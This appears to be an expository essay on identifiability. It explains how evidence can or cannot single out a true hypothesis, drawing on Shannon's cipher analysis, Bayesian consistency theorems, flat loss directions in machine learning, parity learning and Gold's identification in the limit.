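# Identifying a True Hypothesis Without a Verification Signal

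## What it takes for evidence to identify a hypothesis

Evidence identifies a hypothesis when it rules out every rival. Often it doesn't, because two or more hypotheses can fit even a large amount of evidence equally well. This problem arises in statistics, linguistics, cryptography and machine learning, and each field has its own terms for it. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) includes a table of rough synonyms, which lists the statistician's "identifiable statistical model" alongside the computer scientist's "computable function".

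Identifying a true hypothesis is hard when no teacher marks the learner's answers and no experiment settles them. Broadly, a learner can identify the truth only if it observes something that the truth and its rivals predict differently, or assumes something that rules out the rivals in advance. But a learner without labels (answers already marked as correct) may still have plenty of distinguishing evidence, as codebreakers often do when they succeed without an answer key.

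### The terms

A *hypothesis* is a candidate account of the world that assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. An example is "This coin lands heads 51% of the time." A simple substitution cipher illustrates the remaining terms. It replaces each letter of a message with another letter, using a secret rearrangement of the alphabet called the key. Someone who intercepts the encrypted message, or ciphertext, knows the method but not the key, and each possible original message is a hypothesis.

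Lin (2024), in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*, gives the example of the ciphertext XYZ, which could stand for CAT or DOG. If every key is equally likely, each message produces XYZ with probability 1 in 15,600 (26 × 25 × 24). Any other ciphertext is also equally likely under both messages, so they are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to everything the learner can observe. The *equivalence class* of a hypothesis is the set of all hypotheses observationally equivalent to it. For CAT, that is every string of three different letters, including QXV. TOO is not in this class, and XYZ rules it out, because a message with a doubled letter always produces a ciphertext with a doubled letter. The absence of a repeated letter in XYZ is a *verification signal*, which is any observation whose probability differs between the true hypothesis and a rival, and it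 is available here without anyone labeling anything.

XYZ therefore gives the reader *partial identification*, meaning that it narrows the answer to a set with more than one member. A hypothesis is *identifiable* if no other hypothesis in the class is observationally equivalent to it, and a feature of a hypothesis is identifiable if all observationally equivalent hypotheses in the class share it. From XYZ, the reader can identify that the message repeats no letter, but not what its first letter is. Identifiability depends on which hypotheses are in the class. If the reader already knew that the message was either CAT or TOO, XYZ would be enough to identify it as CAT.

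A *symmetry* is a change to a hypothesis that leaves its predictions unchanged. For example, swapping C and D throughout the message and making the matching swap in the key produces the same ciphertext. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. An English reader favours CAT over QXV only because of their prior, since the ciphertext fits both equally well.

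### A cipher that plausibility cannot break

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon asked what an enemy with unlimited time and manpower could learn from an intercepted message. He had worked out the theory in a classified 1945 report. In *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie argues that information theory grew out of this work on ciphers.

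Suppose that the key is a random string of letters as long as the message, that each key letter fixes how far along the alphabet the sender moves the corresponding letter of the message, and that the sender never uses a key twice. An enemy intercepts five letters. For every five-letter message there is exactly one key that would have turned it into those five letters. All keys are equally likely, so each message gives the intercepted text the same probability, 1 in 26⁵, or about 1 in 12 million. Bayes' theorem gives the enemy's new probability for a message M after seeing the ciphertext E:

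P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E)

Because P(E | M) is the same for every M, it equals P(E). The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so P(M | E) equals the prior P(M). Shannon proved that having P(E | M) = P(E) for all E and M is necessary and sufficient for what he called perfect secrecy.

The enemy can still try all 12 million keys, but doing so produces every five-letter string exactly once. The decipherments that make sense are therefore all the five-letter texts that make sense, a list the enemy could have written before intercepting anything. The interception reveals only the length of the message, so it cannot correct a mistaken prior about which five-letter text was sent.

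### A cipher that plausibility can break

A simple substitution cipher uses one key of fixed size for the entire message. The key is one of the 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to rearrange the alphabet, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 88.4. The enemy therefore needs 88.4 bits of information to identify the key, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

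English supplies them through its redundancy. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries only about 1.5 by the conventional estimate, because so much of a text is predictable from what surrounds it (U after Q, for instance). The difference is 3.2 bits a letter. To put it another way, each further letter multiplies the number of possible strings by 26 but the number of sensible ones by only about 2.8, so a wrong key's chance of producing sense falls by a factor of about nine. The expected number of wrong keys that still yield a sensible text of N letters is roughly

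2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

At 20 letters, that comes to about 22 million keys, though many of them give the same message. At 28 letters the expected number is less than one, and at 40 it is about one trillionth. Shannon called the length at which it reaches one the unicity distance. This equals the size of the key in bits divided by the redundancy in bits per letter, which here is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

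Lin proves that the ciphertext reveals only the message's pattern of repeated letters, and a vast number of meaningless strings share any given pattern. The enemy uses knowledge of English to rule them out. An assumption about which messages are plausible can replace an answer key because it excludes rival messages faster than the cipher adds them. With a random key as long as the message, however, each extra letter adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the enemy can never rule out all the rivals.

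A cipher with a short key can also be unbreakable if the language has no redundancy. Shannon considered an artificial language in which all letters are equally likely and each is independent of the ones before it, so every string makes as much sense as every other. If a message in this language is encrypted by simple substitution, which has an 88-bit key, then even after a million letters of ciphertext every key is exactly as probable as it was at the start. Plausibility is therefore a useful check only to the extent that wrong answers look less plausible than the right one.

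The figure of 28 is somewhat doubtful. Shannon reported that experiment put the true value for simple substitution between 20 and 30 letters. His summary gets "about 30" by mistakenly taking the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20, which Diffie corrects to about 27. Shannon also assumed a lower redundancy than the modern figure, and with that redundancy the corrected division would give 38. Shannon's fuller calculation allows for the parts of the key that a short text never uses and gives 27, so the agreement with the textbook 28 is partly luck. Lin took passages from six known novels as the complete set of possible messages and found that more than 99% of them were unique at 18 letters. Six novels are a much smaller class than all of English, which makes the task easier, but models built from public tables of English letter sequences predicted the result far better than the classical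 formula did.

The redundancy of English is an estimate. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses language models to measure how predictable English is and finds a value consistent with 1 bit per character, which would lower the unicity distance to about 24 letters. However, some of that predictability comes from the long-range structure that *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes, and a 24-letter cryptogram is too short to have any.

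Evidence can identify a whole message but only part of the key that encrypted it. Lin's example, ATTACKATDAWN, uses seven different letters. Someone who has both the message and its ciphertext knows how the key maps those seven letters but not how it maps the other 19, so 19! keys (about 10¹⁷) remain possible.

### Three failures that look alike

A learner may fail to find the answer because it has too little data, because no data of the available kind can separate the hypotheses, or because it cannot compute the answer that the data determine. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that confusing these reasons leads people who train machine-learning systems to waste resources on problems that a bigger model will never solve.

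Another of Shannon's examples shows that a problem that only needs more data can differ very slightly from one that no amount of data can solve. A language has two letters, 0 and 1, and the key either leaves a text alone or swaps the letters throughout. If 0 makes up a third of the language, and the enemy knows this, then every intercepted letter shifts the odds between the two keys by a factor of two, and a few dozen letters will usually settle the matter. If 0 makes up 49%, the task is like telling a coin that lands heads 49% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time. That takes thousands of flips, as Zhao notes, but it can always be done. At exactly 50%, the swap is a symmetry, and the odds stay even however long the text is. They also stay even at 49%, or at a third, if the enemy doesn't know which letter is more common, because "0 is rare and the key did nothing" makes the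 same predictions as "0 is common and the key swapped the letters".

Prijatelj and colleagues use "sample complexity" for the number of observations a learner needs to reach a preset level of certainty. That number is large for the 49% language, and no number is enough for the 50% language.

Even when the evidence identifies a hypothesis, finding it may take too much computation. Forty letters of an ordinary substitution cipher nearly always determine the message, but Shannon estimated that an enemy testing one key every microsecond would need about three trillion years to find it. People can solve these ciphers by hand because they can test a guess about one letter without guessing the rest. If every test halved the remaining keys, 88 tests would be enough. Modern ciphers don't allow such partial tests. Zhao gives the example of AES, a standard encryption method. Under the usual assumptions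 of cryptography, no algorithm with a feasible running time can use sample messages and their encryptions to learn what an unknown key does, although a learner with unlimited computing power could.

Even a careful classification can confuse these failures. Zhao sorts learning problems into five levels by the feedback they offer, from none to immediate verification of every answer, and places the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop) at the bottom, among hypotheses that produce identical observations. That placement is doubtful. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, so "it stops" and "it runs for ever" predict different observations. The difficulty is that there is no general method for working out how long to wait.

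All of this assumes that the class of hypotheses contains the truth. If the message was in Finnish, an enemy who considers only English has what Prijatelj and colleagues call a misspecified hypothesis set. They show how a learner can detect this problem when the observations falsify every hypothesis it has. For example, the enemy can detect it if no key turns a long ciphertext into English. If the ciphertext is short, some key will nearly always produce English, so the problem will usually go unnoticed.

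### Being right and knowing it

A learner can converge on the truth without knowing that it has. For example, a codebreaker who lists a cipher's symbols as they appear will eventually have the complete list, but may never see anything that shows it is complete. The same is true in general of learning from true examples alone.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such a mark. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same amount and so has only 26 keys, few enough for Shannon to calculate the probability of every reading. He opened a book, put a pencil down at random inside the word "increases", and enciphered the text from there, so that the true message began CREAS. These are the probabilities of the leading readings as the letters come in, with a dash where the probability is negligible:

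| Reading | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters | 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAS (true) | 3% | 4% | 11% | 37% | 100% |
| ETGCU | 13% | 9% | – | – | – |
| TIVRJ | 11% | 28% | 17% | – | – |
| LANJB | 3% | 13% | 25% | – | – |
| PERNF | 2% | 8% | 44% | 63% | – |

An enemy who always chose the most probable candidate would have been wrong four times in a row, with more confidence each time, before being right. The growing confidence was therefore no sign that the enemy was getting closer to the answer. This is only one cryptogram, and the probabilities were calculated correctly, since a candidate with a probability of 63% can easily be wrong.

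A better guide is how many rival hypotheses the evidence can exclude. Shannon's rule is to trust a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and to treat it as highly suspicious if the text is about that length or shorter. He was thinking of clever analysts who had read solutions into their material, as in the supposed Bacon ciphers in Shakespeare.

A recent case is the Zodiac-340 cipher, a cryptogram of 340 symbols that a serial killer in the San Francisco Bay area posted in 1969. It went unsolved until December 2020, when David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke announced a solution. Nobody has identified the killer, so nobody can ask him whether the solution is right. Von zur Gathen calculates in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* that the unicity distance of the system lies between 80 and 152 symbols, well short of 340. The upper figure includes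 a generous allowance for misspellings and other irregularities, which alone accounts for 244 of the 563 bits of key. Each exception a solver permits gives wrong solutions another way to fit, so it takes a longer text to rule them out. Von zur Gathen wrote the system down after the solution was known, and may have left out other schemes that the solvers would have accepted. On his figures, though, each symbol contributes about 3.7 bits towards excluding rivals, so those schemes would have to add some 700 bits of freedom before a false solution of that length became likely.

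## Why equivalent hypotheses leave the loss flat

No learner, even one with unlimited data and computing time, can reliably tell which of two observationally equivalent hypotheses is true. Shannon's example of a random key as long as the message was one case, and the general proof takes a few lines.

### Two proofs

A learner choosing between equivalent hypotheses H₁ and H₂ receives data with the same distribution whichever is true. Its answer depends only on the data and perhaps its own random choices, so it names H₁ with the same probability q in both cases. It is therefore right with probability q when H₁ is true and at most 1 − q when H₂ is true. For example, a learner that is right 90% of the time under H₁ is right at most 10% of the time under H₂. The best success rate it can guarantee in both cases is 50%, which it could get by tossing a coin and ignoring the data.

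This argument holds for any number of observations, so collecting more doesn't help. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) note that nobody can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter (an adjustable number in a model), meaning that no estimate is sure to approach the true value as the data accumulate.

The second proof extends the Bayesian calculation for Shannon's cipher to any two equivalent hypotheses. In terms of odds, for any data D,

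P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The last ratio equals 1 for any D, so someone who starts out thinking H₁ is four times as likely as H₂ will still think so after a million observations.

The probability of H₁ can still rise a lot. Suppose the learner starts with 8% on H₁, 2% on H₂ and 90% on other hypotheses, and the evidence rules out all the others. H₁ ends at 80% and H₂ at 20%. Both probabilities have risen tenfold, because every observation that raised H₁ raised H₂ by the same factor.

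### When the hypotheses are only nearly equivalent

The first proof extends to hypotheses that differ slightly. Let T be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that H₁ and H₂ give to any event in the data. A learner that names H₁ with probability q under H₁ names it with probability at least q − T under H₂. Its two error probabilities therefore sum to at least 1 − T, so the larger is at least (1 − T)/2.

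Take one coin that lands heads 50% of the time and another that lands heads 51% of the time. After 2,500 flips, a standard bound called Pinsker's inequality puts T at no more than about 0.50, so the larger error probability is at least about 0.25. The best possible rule actually does a little worse than that. The fair coin gives 1,250 heads on average and the other gives 1,275, but either count typically strays from its average by about 25. Guessing "fair" below 1,262.5 heads and "biased" above it is wrong about 31% of the time. More flips cure the problem:

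| Flips | Gap between the average counts | Typical deviation | Error rate of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 16% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 100 | 2.3% |
| 90,000 | 900 | 150 | 0.13% |

For two coins with the same bias from different mints, the gap is zero and the error rate is 50% in every row. So a learner might find it hard to tell after 2,500 flips which kind of problem it has.

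### What the convergence theorems assume

According to some famous theorems, Bayesian learners' beliefs converge on the truth, or on each other, almost regardless of their priors. These theorems might seem to offer a way around the limit.

Joseph Doob proved the best-known Bayesian consistency theorem in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) states that if the true parameter is drawn from the learner's own prior, then with probability 1 the learner's beliefs concentrate around the truth as the data accumulate. The theorem assumes a technical condition on how the probabilities vary with the parameter. It also assumes identifiability, meaning that different parameter values always give different distributions.

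The proof uses that assumption in its second step. The first step recovers the distribution from an endless sequence of observations, which is possible because the frequency of each event settles at its probability. The second step recovers the parameter from the distribution, which is possible only if a single parameter value produces that distribution. If H₁ and H₂ both produce it, the second step has two answers.

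Another step in Miller's proof doesn't require identifiability. The learner's expected value for any quantity with a finite average under the prior converges to some limit as the observations come in. Identifiability is needed only to show that this limit is the true value. So a Bayesian learner's opinions settle even on unidentifiable questions. In the example above they settled at 80% and 20%, and the way they settled would not have distinguished that case from one in which the data determined the answer.

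Critics of Doob's theorem have usually objected that it guarantees success only on a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability 1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of an agent who is certain from the start that the parameter is zero, and so never learns any other value. Miller replies that for models with finitely many parameters, a well-spread prior makes the exceptions negligible. He concedes that the theorem does not guarantee success at any particular value, and that with infinitely many parameters the exceptions may be very numerous. Later researchers tried to improve on Doob's result. According to *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025), Andrew Walker's 1969 approach used results about non-Bayesian estimators, but it too required identifiability.

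Applying Doob's theorem to a model with a symmetry requires removing the symmetry first. A mixture model, for example, treats data as coming from several unlabelled groups, and renumbering the groups changes no prediction. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) restricts the parameters to a region where each mixture has only one description, and applies the theorem there. This is sensible when the numbering doesn't matter, but it doesn't establish which group is number one.

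In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different priors watch the same stream of observations, their forecasts of the entire future converge, provided neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a sceptic who initially gives a coin an 11% chance of heads and an optimist who gives it 89%. The simulated coin's true chance of heads is 65%, and after 600 flips, 386 of them heads, the two forecasts for the next flip are 64% and 65%. (Strictly, this coin falls under a different theorem, because both priors gave probability zero to a chance of exactly 65%.) If one person is certain that the chance is 30% and another is certain that it is 75%, their forecasts never get any closer.

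The convergence here is in forecasts of observations. Suppose the sceptic also believes that the coin came from one mint, the optimist believes it came from another, and both mints make the same range of coins. The flips will bring their forecasts together but leave their disagreement about the mint unchanged. If they had agreed about the bias from the start, their forecasts would have matched before the first flip, and the theorem would have added nothing.

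### From equal probabilities to a flat loss

A machine-learning program usually looks for a good hypothesis by adjusting parameters to reduce a number called the loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the data, so a hypothesis that fits better has a lower loss. Equivalent hypotheses assign the same probability to every data set, so they always have the same loss. If a continuous path of equivalent hypotheses runs through parameter space, the parameters can move along it without changing the training loss. The direction of such a path is a *flat direction*.

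The simplest example has two parameters, a and b. Each observation comes from a normal distribution with mean a + b and variance 1. If the observations average 3, the loss per observation is, apart from a constant,

½(a + b − 3)²

The loss has the same minimum value at every point on the line a + b = 3, including (1.5, 1.5), (4, −1) and (1000, −997). The data therefore determine a + b but give no information about a − b.

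Gradient descent is the standard way of reducing a loss. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and the program repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Here both entries of the gradient are a + b − 3, so every step changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b keeps its starting value. The starting point therefore determines which solution the program reaches. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1.5, 1.5), and starting from (5, 0), it ends at (4, −1). Both solutions have the lowest possible loss, but even the sign of b differs between them.

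The Fisher information matrix measures how much the data reveal about each direction in parameter space. To build it, one takes the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the parameters, multiplies them in pairs, and averages over the observations that the hypothesis predicts. For n observations in this example the result is

n × [ 1 1 ; 1 1 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its eigenvalues, which give the amount of information along its natural axes, are 2n for the direction (1, 1) and 0 for the direction (1, −1). The information about the sum grows with every observation, while the information about the difference stays at zero.

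A Bayesian learner has the same problem. If a and b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, their sum and difference each start with variance 2. After n observations, the variance of the sum falls to 2/(1 + 2n), which is about 0.01 when n is 100, while the variance of the difference stays at 2.

### The rank test and its conditions

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved a general test for local identifiability. A point in parameter space is locally identifiable if no other point within some small distance of it is observationally equivalent. Under weak regularity conditions, this holds exactly when the information matrix at that point is nonsingular, meaning that it has no zero eigenvalue. In the example above, the matrix has rank 1 because the data are informative about only one direction, but identifying both parameters locally requires rank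 2. One extra observation of *a* alone would raise the rank to 2.

The regularity conditions matter more than the word "weak" suggests. The possible parameter values must form an open set, and each must give a proper probability distribution. These distributions must all allow the same range of observations, and the probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters. The information matrix must be finite, vary continuously, and keep the same rank throughout some neighbourhood of the point being tested. A later note with the same main title, *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), remarks that these conditions have no direct statistical or economic meaning and serve only to make the theorem work.

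That note gives an example where the test misleads in both directions. Each observation is normal with mean θ² and variance 1, as might happen if someone recorded the difference between a treated and an untreated subject without noting which was which. The information per observation is 4θ². At θ = 3 the information is 36, so the test is satisfied, yet θ = −3 makes exactly the same predictions. At θ = 0 the information is zero, so the test fails, yet θ = 0 is identifiable because no other value of θ gives a mean of zero.

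The failure at θ = 3 occurs because the result is only local. The information matrix describes only the immediate surroundings, and the rival is six units away. *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (2017) makes the same point about receivers that must estimate a channel's distortion without knowing the transmitted signal. The matrix can be nonsingular there even though a sign remains undetermined. Ruling out distant rivals takes separate theorems. The study notes *Rothenberg (1971)* list two from the original paper. Under the simpler one, a model is identifiable everywhere if each parameter equals the average of some known function of the data. The sum a + b meets this condition because it is the average of the observations themselves.

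The rank is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 at all nearby points, so Rothenberg's theorem doesn't apply at θ = 0. *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) describes small changes in a direction with a zero eigenvalue as indistinguishable "to second order". Moving θ from 0 to 0.1 moves the mean by only 0.01. The number of observations needed to detect a shift grows with its inverse square, so this shift takes 100 times as many as a shift of 0.1 would, but it can be detected with enough observations.

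The test can also fail when the range of possible observations depends on the parameter. If numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, the 2022 note calculates an information of zero, because a small increase in θ lowers the log-probability of every observation by the same amount. But θ is still identifiable, since a single observation of 4.1 rules out θ = 4, and the largest observation approaches the true value as the sample grows.

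### What a zero gradient does not prove

Equivalent hypotheses produce a flat loss, but a gradient can be zero or very small for several other reasons, so a program that has stopped improving has not necessarily run into equivalent hypotheses.

In the squared-mean example, if the observations average 9, the loss is ½(9 − θ²)², and its derivative at θ = 0 is zero. A program that starts at θ = 0 therefore stays there, although the loss is 40.5 there and 0 at θ = 3 and θ = −3. Starting from 0.001 leads to 3, and starting from −0.001 leads to −3. The data rule out θ = 0 but do not determine the sign of θ, so the sign the program reaches depends entirely on where it starts.

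A loss can also have plateaus, stretches where it is flat even though better values lie elsewhere. Imagine a model which predicts that a machine fails above some threshold temperature, and one test at every whole degree, with failures from 70 degrees upwards. Moving the threshold from 50.2 to 50.3 changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero. But a threshold of 50.5 gets 19 tests wrong and one of 69.5 gets none wrong. Only the stretch between 69 and 70 is flat for lack of evidence, and a further test at 69.5 degrees would shorten it. (Some reinforcement-learning methods stop updating for another reason again, when all the answers a model has tried earn the same score.)

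*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) trains networks whose units have flat stretches of this kind, where ordinary gradients vanish. A different update rule, which also used only local information about the loss, solved the problem efficiently. The data were the same, so they had already determined the answer.

Researchers often call a model "sloppy" when its loss is nearly flat in some directions. Suppose observations now come in pairs, one with mean a + b and the other with mean a + 1.01b, both with variance 1. The two means differ by 0.01b, so the pair identifies both parameters. But the information matrix for one pair has eigenvalues of about 4.02 and 0.000025. To get the typical error down to 0.1, a learner needs about 25 pairs in the well-measured direction and about four million in the other.

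The same imbalance slows gradient descent. The steep direction limits the step size, and at the step size that settles that direction fastest, halving the error in the shallow direction takes about 112,000 steps. A program might well look finished long before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that conditioning techniques, which rescale a problem so that its directions are more equally steep, can speed up training by orders of magnitude. Rescaling would remove the need for those 112,000 steps, but the program would still need all four million pairs because rescaling adds no information.

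### A function that data reveal and gradients hide

Parity functions show a striking gap between what the data determine and what a gradient reveals. The learner must identify a secret subset of the d positions in a string. Each example is a random string of d zeros and ones, labeled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even.

With d = 30 there are about a billion candidate subsets. A wrong candidate agrees with each new label half the time, so the number of wrong candidates that fit all 50 examples is, on average, about one millionth, and the data nearly always identify the true subset. Each example also gives one equation in 30 unknowns, in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations almost instantly.

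Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a neural network on the problem, using one hidden layer of 10d units, which is large enough to represent every parity function. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

Their explanation concerns how much the gradient depends on which subset is the secret one. With squared error, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is an average, over all inputs, of the correct label multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's output to its parameters. In other words, it is a correlation between the parity function and that sensitivity. Any two different parity functions are completely uncorrelated with each other, and no fixed function can correlate strongly with many functions that are mutually uncorrelated. If G² is an upper bound on the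 average squared sensitivity, the squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parity functions add up to at most G². The average over possible secrets therefore satisfies

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

For d = 30, changing the secret subset typically moves the gradient by at most about G/32,768, so the program gets almost the same gradient whichever subset is right. The bound holds for any architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help unless it makes G enormous.

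Researchers disagree about how much this proves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a formal result that gradient-based methods need a number of steps that grows exponentially with d, but the result assumes a tiny error in each gradient. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) objects that this does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, cannot learn parities. The right algorithm could reconstruct the secret from the gradients on a list of random inputs, and the paper conjectures that a carefully chosen starting network would let gradient descent do so in a feasible time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) repeats the objection. The objection seems right, because the gradient on a single example depends on that example's label, and the elimination method needs only a list of labels. Averaging over many examples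 obscures the signal. The experiment still shows what happens with an ordinary network and an ordinary starting point.

Parity also counts against Zhao's view that the information structure of a task, rather than the choice of algorithm, limits how much progress is possible. The examples are easy to get, the labels contain no errors and the answer is easy to compute, but whether the learner succeeds still depends on the algorithm.

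In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added labels for an intermediate step. Each example was a set of k images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and the final label was the parity of the slopes. One network trained on the final label alone for 20,000 steps. Another also received the slope of each line and trained for only 2,500 steps. The second did far better as k grew, and eventually the first made no progress. Part of the benefit was a clearer gradient, but the slope labels also determined which of the network's two internal values means "up". The final labels can't determine this when k is even, because swapping "up" and "down" in every image leaves every parity unchanged.

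### How a flat set yields a single answer

When equally good solutions form a line, programs almost always return one point on it without reporting that the others exist. Something other than the data must have determined which point, and often nobody chose that factor deliberately.

Sometimes the choice is made explicitly through regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, commonly one that grows with the squares of the parameters. In the example with mean a + b, adding 0.005(a² + b²) gives the loss a unique minimum at about (1.49, 1.49), and gradient descent eventually reaches it from every starting point. A hundred runs from random starts would end at the same point to several decimal places. If the penalty weighted b² four times as heavily as a², the runs would all end at the same point near (2.4, 0.6) instead, and would predict the observations just as well.

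Without a penalty, the training method determines which solution is reached, and researchers call its tendency to favour some solutions over others its *implicit bias*. In this example, gradient descent always ends at the point on the line nearest to where it started, but which point is nearest depends on how the model's parameters are defined. Replacing b with 2c leaves the possible predictions unchanged. Starting from zero, however, c now moves twice as fast as a, and training ends at a = 0.6 and c = 1.2, so b is 2.4, compared with 1.5 under the original parameters from the same start. Researchers who infer an agent's goals from its behaviour face flat sets of the same kind, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that existing methods get a unique answer only by adding restrictions, "often implicitly".

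A prior can also make the learner very confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the prior variance of b is still 1 but that of a is 0.01, perhaps because someone thought a was probably small. With plenty of data averaging 3, the learner concludes that a is 0.03, give or take 0.1. This margin is narrow because the prior on a was narrow. If the truth is a = 4 and b = −1, the learner is wrong by about 40 times its stated margin of error, and more observations of this kind will not correct it.

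The curvature of the loss can mislead in the same way. With the penalty of 0.005(a² + b²), the loss per observation curves upwards in every direction, including along the line a + b = 3, so a check for flat directions would find none. The penalty accounts for all of the curvature along that line, which is 0.01. Running the rank test on the likelihood alone avoids this error.

It also helps to vary the starting point, the penalty, the prior and the way the model is written, and see whether the answer changes. If it changes while the fit stays equally good, the data did not determine it. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the data did determine it, because the variations may all share a bias. For example, every prior that treats a and b alike puts them both near 1.5, whatever its width.

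## Learning from true examples alone

A learner can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same observations. If it sees only true examples, it can also fail to rule out a false hypothesis that makes different predictions. Suppose the false hypothesis allows every true item and some false ones. Every example the learner sees will fit it, and no finite number of observations can show that the false items will never appear. Similarly, a codebreaker may have listed every symbol in a cipher without being able to tell that the list is complete.

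### Gold's game

E. Mark Gold turned this problem into a mathematical game in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, who surveyed the field forty years later, write that he was motivated partly by the question of how children learn languages. A child hears many sentences but is seldom given examples of strings of words that are not sentences.

In the game, an adversary picks a set from a class of sets that the learner knows, and lists its members one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat items, but every member must eventually appear. After each item the learner names a set from the class, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner wins, or achieves *identification in the limit*, if after finitely many items it names the correct set and never changes its answer again. A class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner can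 win whichever set the adversary picks and however the adversary lists it. The learner sees only *positive examples*, items known to belong to the set, and no *negative examples*, items labelled as not belonging. A hypothesis is only a set, so it determines which items will appear but not how often.

Take the class of sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. A learner can win by always naming the set that runs from 1 to the largest number so far. Now add one more set to the class, the set of all positive integers. No learner can win any more, because the adversary can do the following:

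1. It lists 1 over and over. The list 1, 1, 1, … is a complete listing of {1}, so a learner that can win on {1} must eventually name {1}.
2. As soon as the learner does so, the adversary switches to 2 and repeats that. If it continued for ever, it would have listed {1, 2} completely, so the learner must eventually name {1, 2}.
3. The adversary then switches to 3, and carries on in the same way.

If the learner never names {1, …, n} at stage n, the adversary stays at that stage and the learner fails on {1, …, n}. If the learner gets through every stage, the adversary lists all the positive integers, and the learner fails on that full set because it has named a wrong, finite set infinitely often. The argument holds however much memory or computing power the learner has.

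The same argument works on any class that contains every finite set of strings and at least one infinite set. One such class is the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Gold showed that this class is not identifiable in the limit.

### Tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that a class of sets is identifiable in the limit if and only if every set in it has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a set L is a finite subset of L such that no proper subset of L in the class contains it.

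To see why tell-tales are enough, suppose the learner has the candidate sets in a numbered list. At each step it names the first candidate that contains every example seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If a wrong candidate earlier in the list than the true set lacks some true member, that member will eventually appear and rule it out. If the wrong candidate instead contains the whole true set and more, its tell-tale can never appear in full, because the true set would then be a smaller candidate containing that tell-tale, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids. The learner therefore eventually stops naming the wrong candidates ahead of the true set, and it settles on the true set once that set's own tell-tale has also appeared.

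The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale in the class above, because any finite collection of positive integers has a largest member m and is therefore contained in the smaller set {1, …, m}.

The sets of multiples of i, one for each positive integer i, form an infinite class that does satisfy Angluin's condition. The number i alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, because any set in the class that contains i consists of the multiples of some divisor of i, and so contains every multiple of i. The learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the truth is the multiples of 6 and the list begins 24, 60, 18, the guesses are 24, 12 and 6, and the guess stays at 6 from then on.

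### Settling on the truth without knowing it

The learner that has reached 6 is right, but it can't know that. The next number might be 3, which would show that the true set was the multiples of 3 or of 1. Only a learner whose guess has fallen to 1 can be sure its guess will never have to change.

*Finite identification* is a stricter standard that requires such certainty. The learner may wait as long as it likes, but it answers only once and must be right. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, show that this requires every hypothesis to have a "definite" tell-tale, a finite set of observations that fits no other hypothesis in the class. An ordinary tell-tale only has to rule out smaller sets contained in the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is the multiples of 6, seeing 6 rules out the multiples of 12 but not the multiples of 3.

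Finite identification can be impossible even with only two candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, consider a language that contains either all strings or only those of even length. A learner can win Gold's game by answering "even" until a string of odd length appears, then "all". But if the language contains only even-length strings, no finite number of examples can confirm this, because the adversary could be withholding strings of odd length.

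Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015), in *Learning Actions Models*, found the same division when a learner observes what an action does. If the action is deterministic, each starting state leads to one result, so a learner that has seen the result from every starting state once knows the action completely. If the action may be random, the learner can identify it only in the limit, because a result it hasn't seen might still occur, just as a coin that has landed heads every time might land tails on the next toss.

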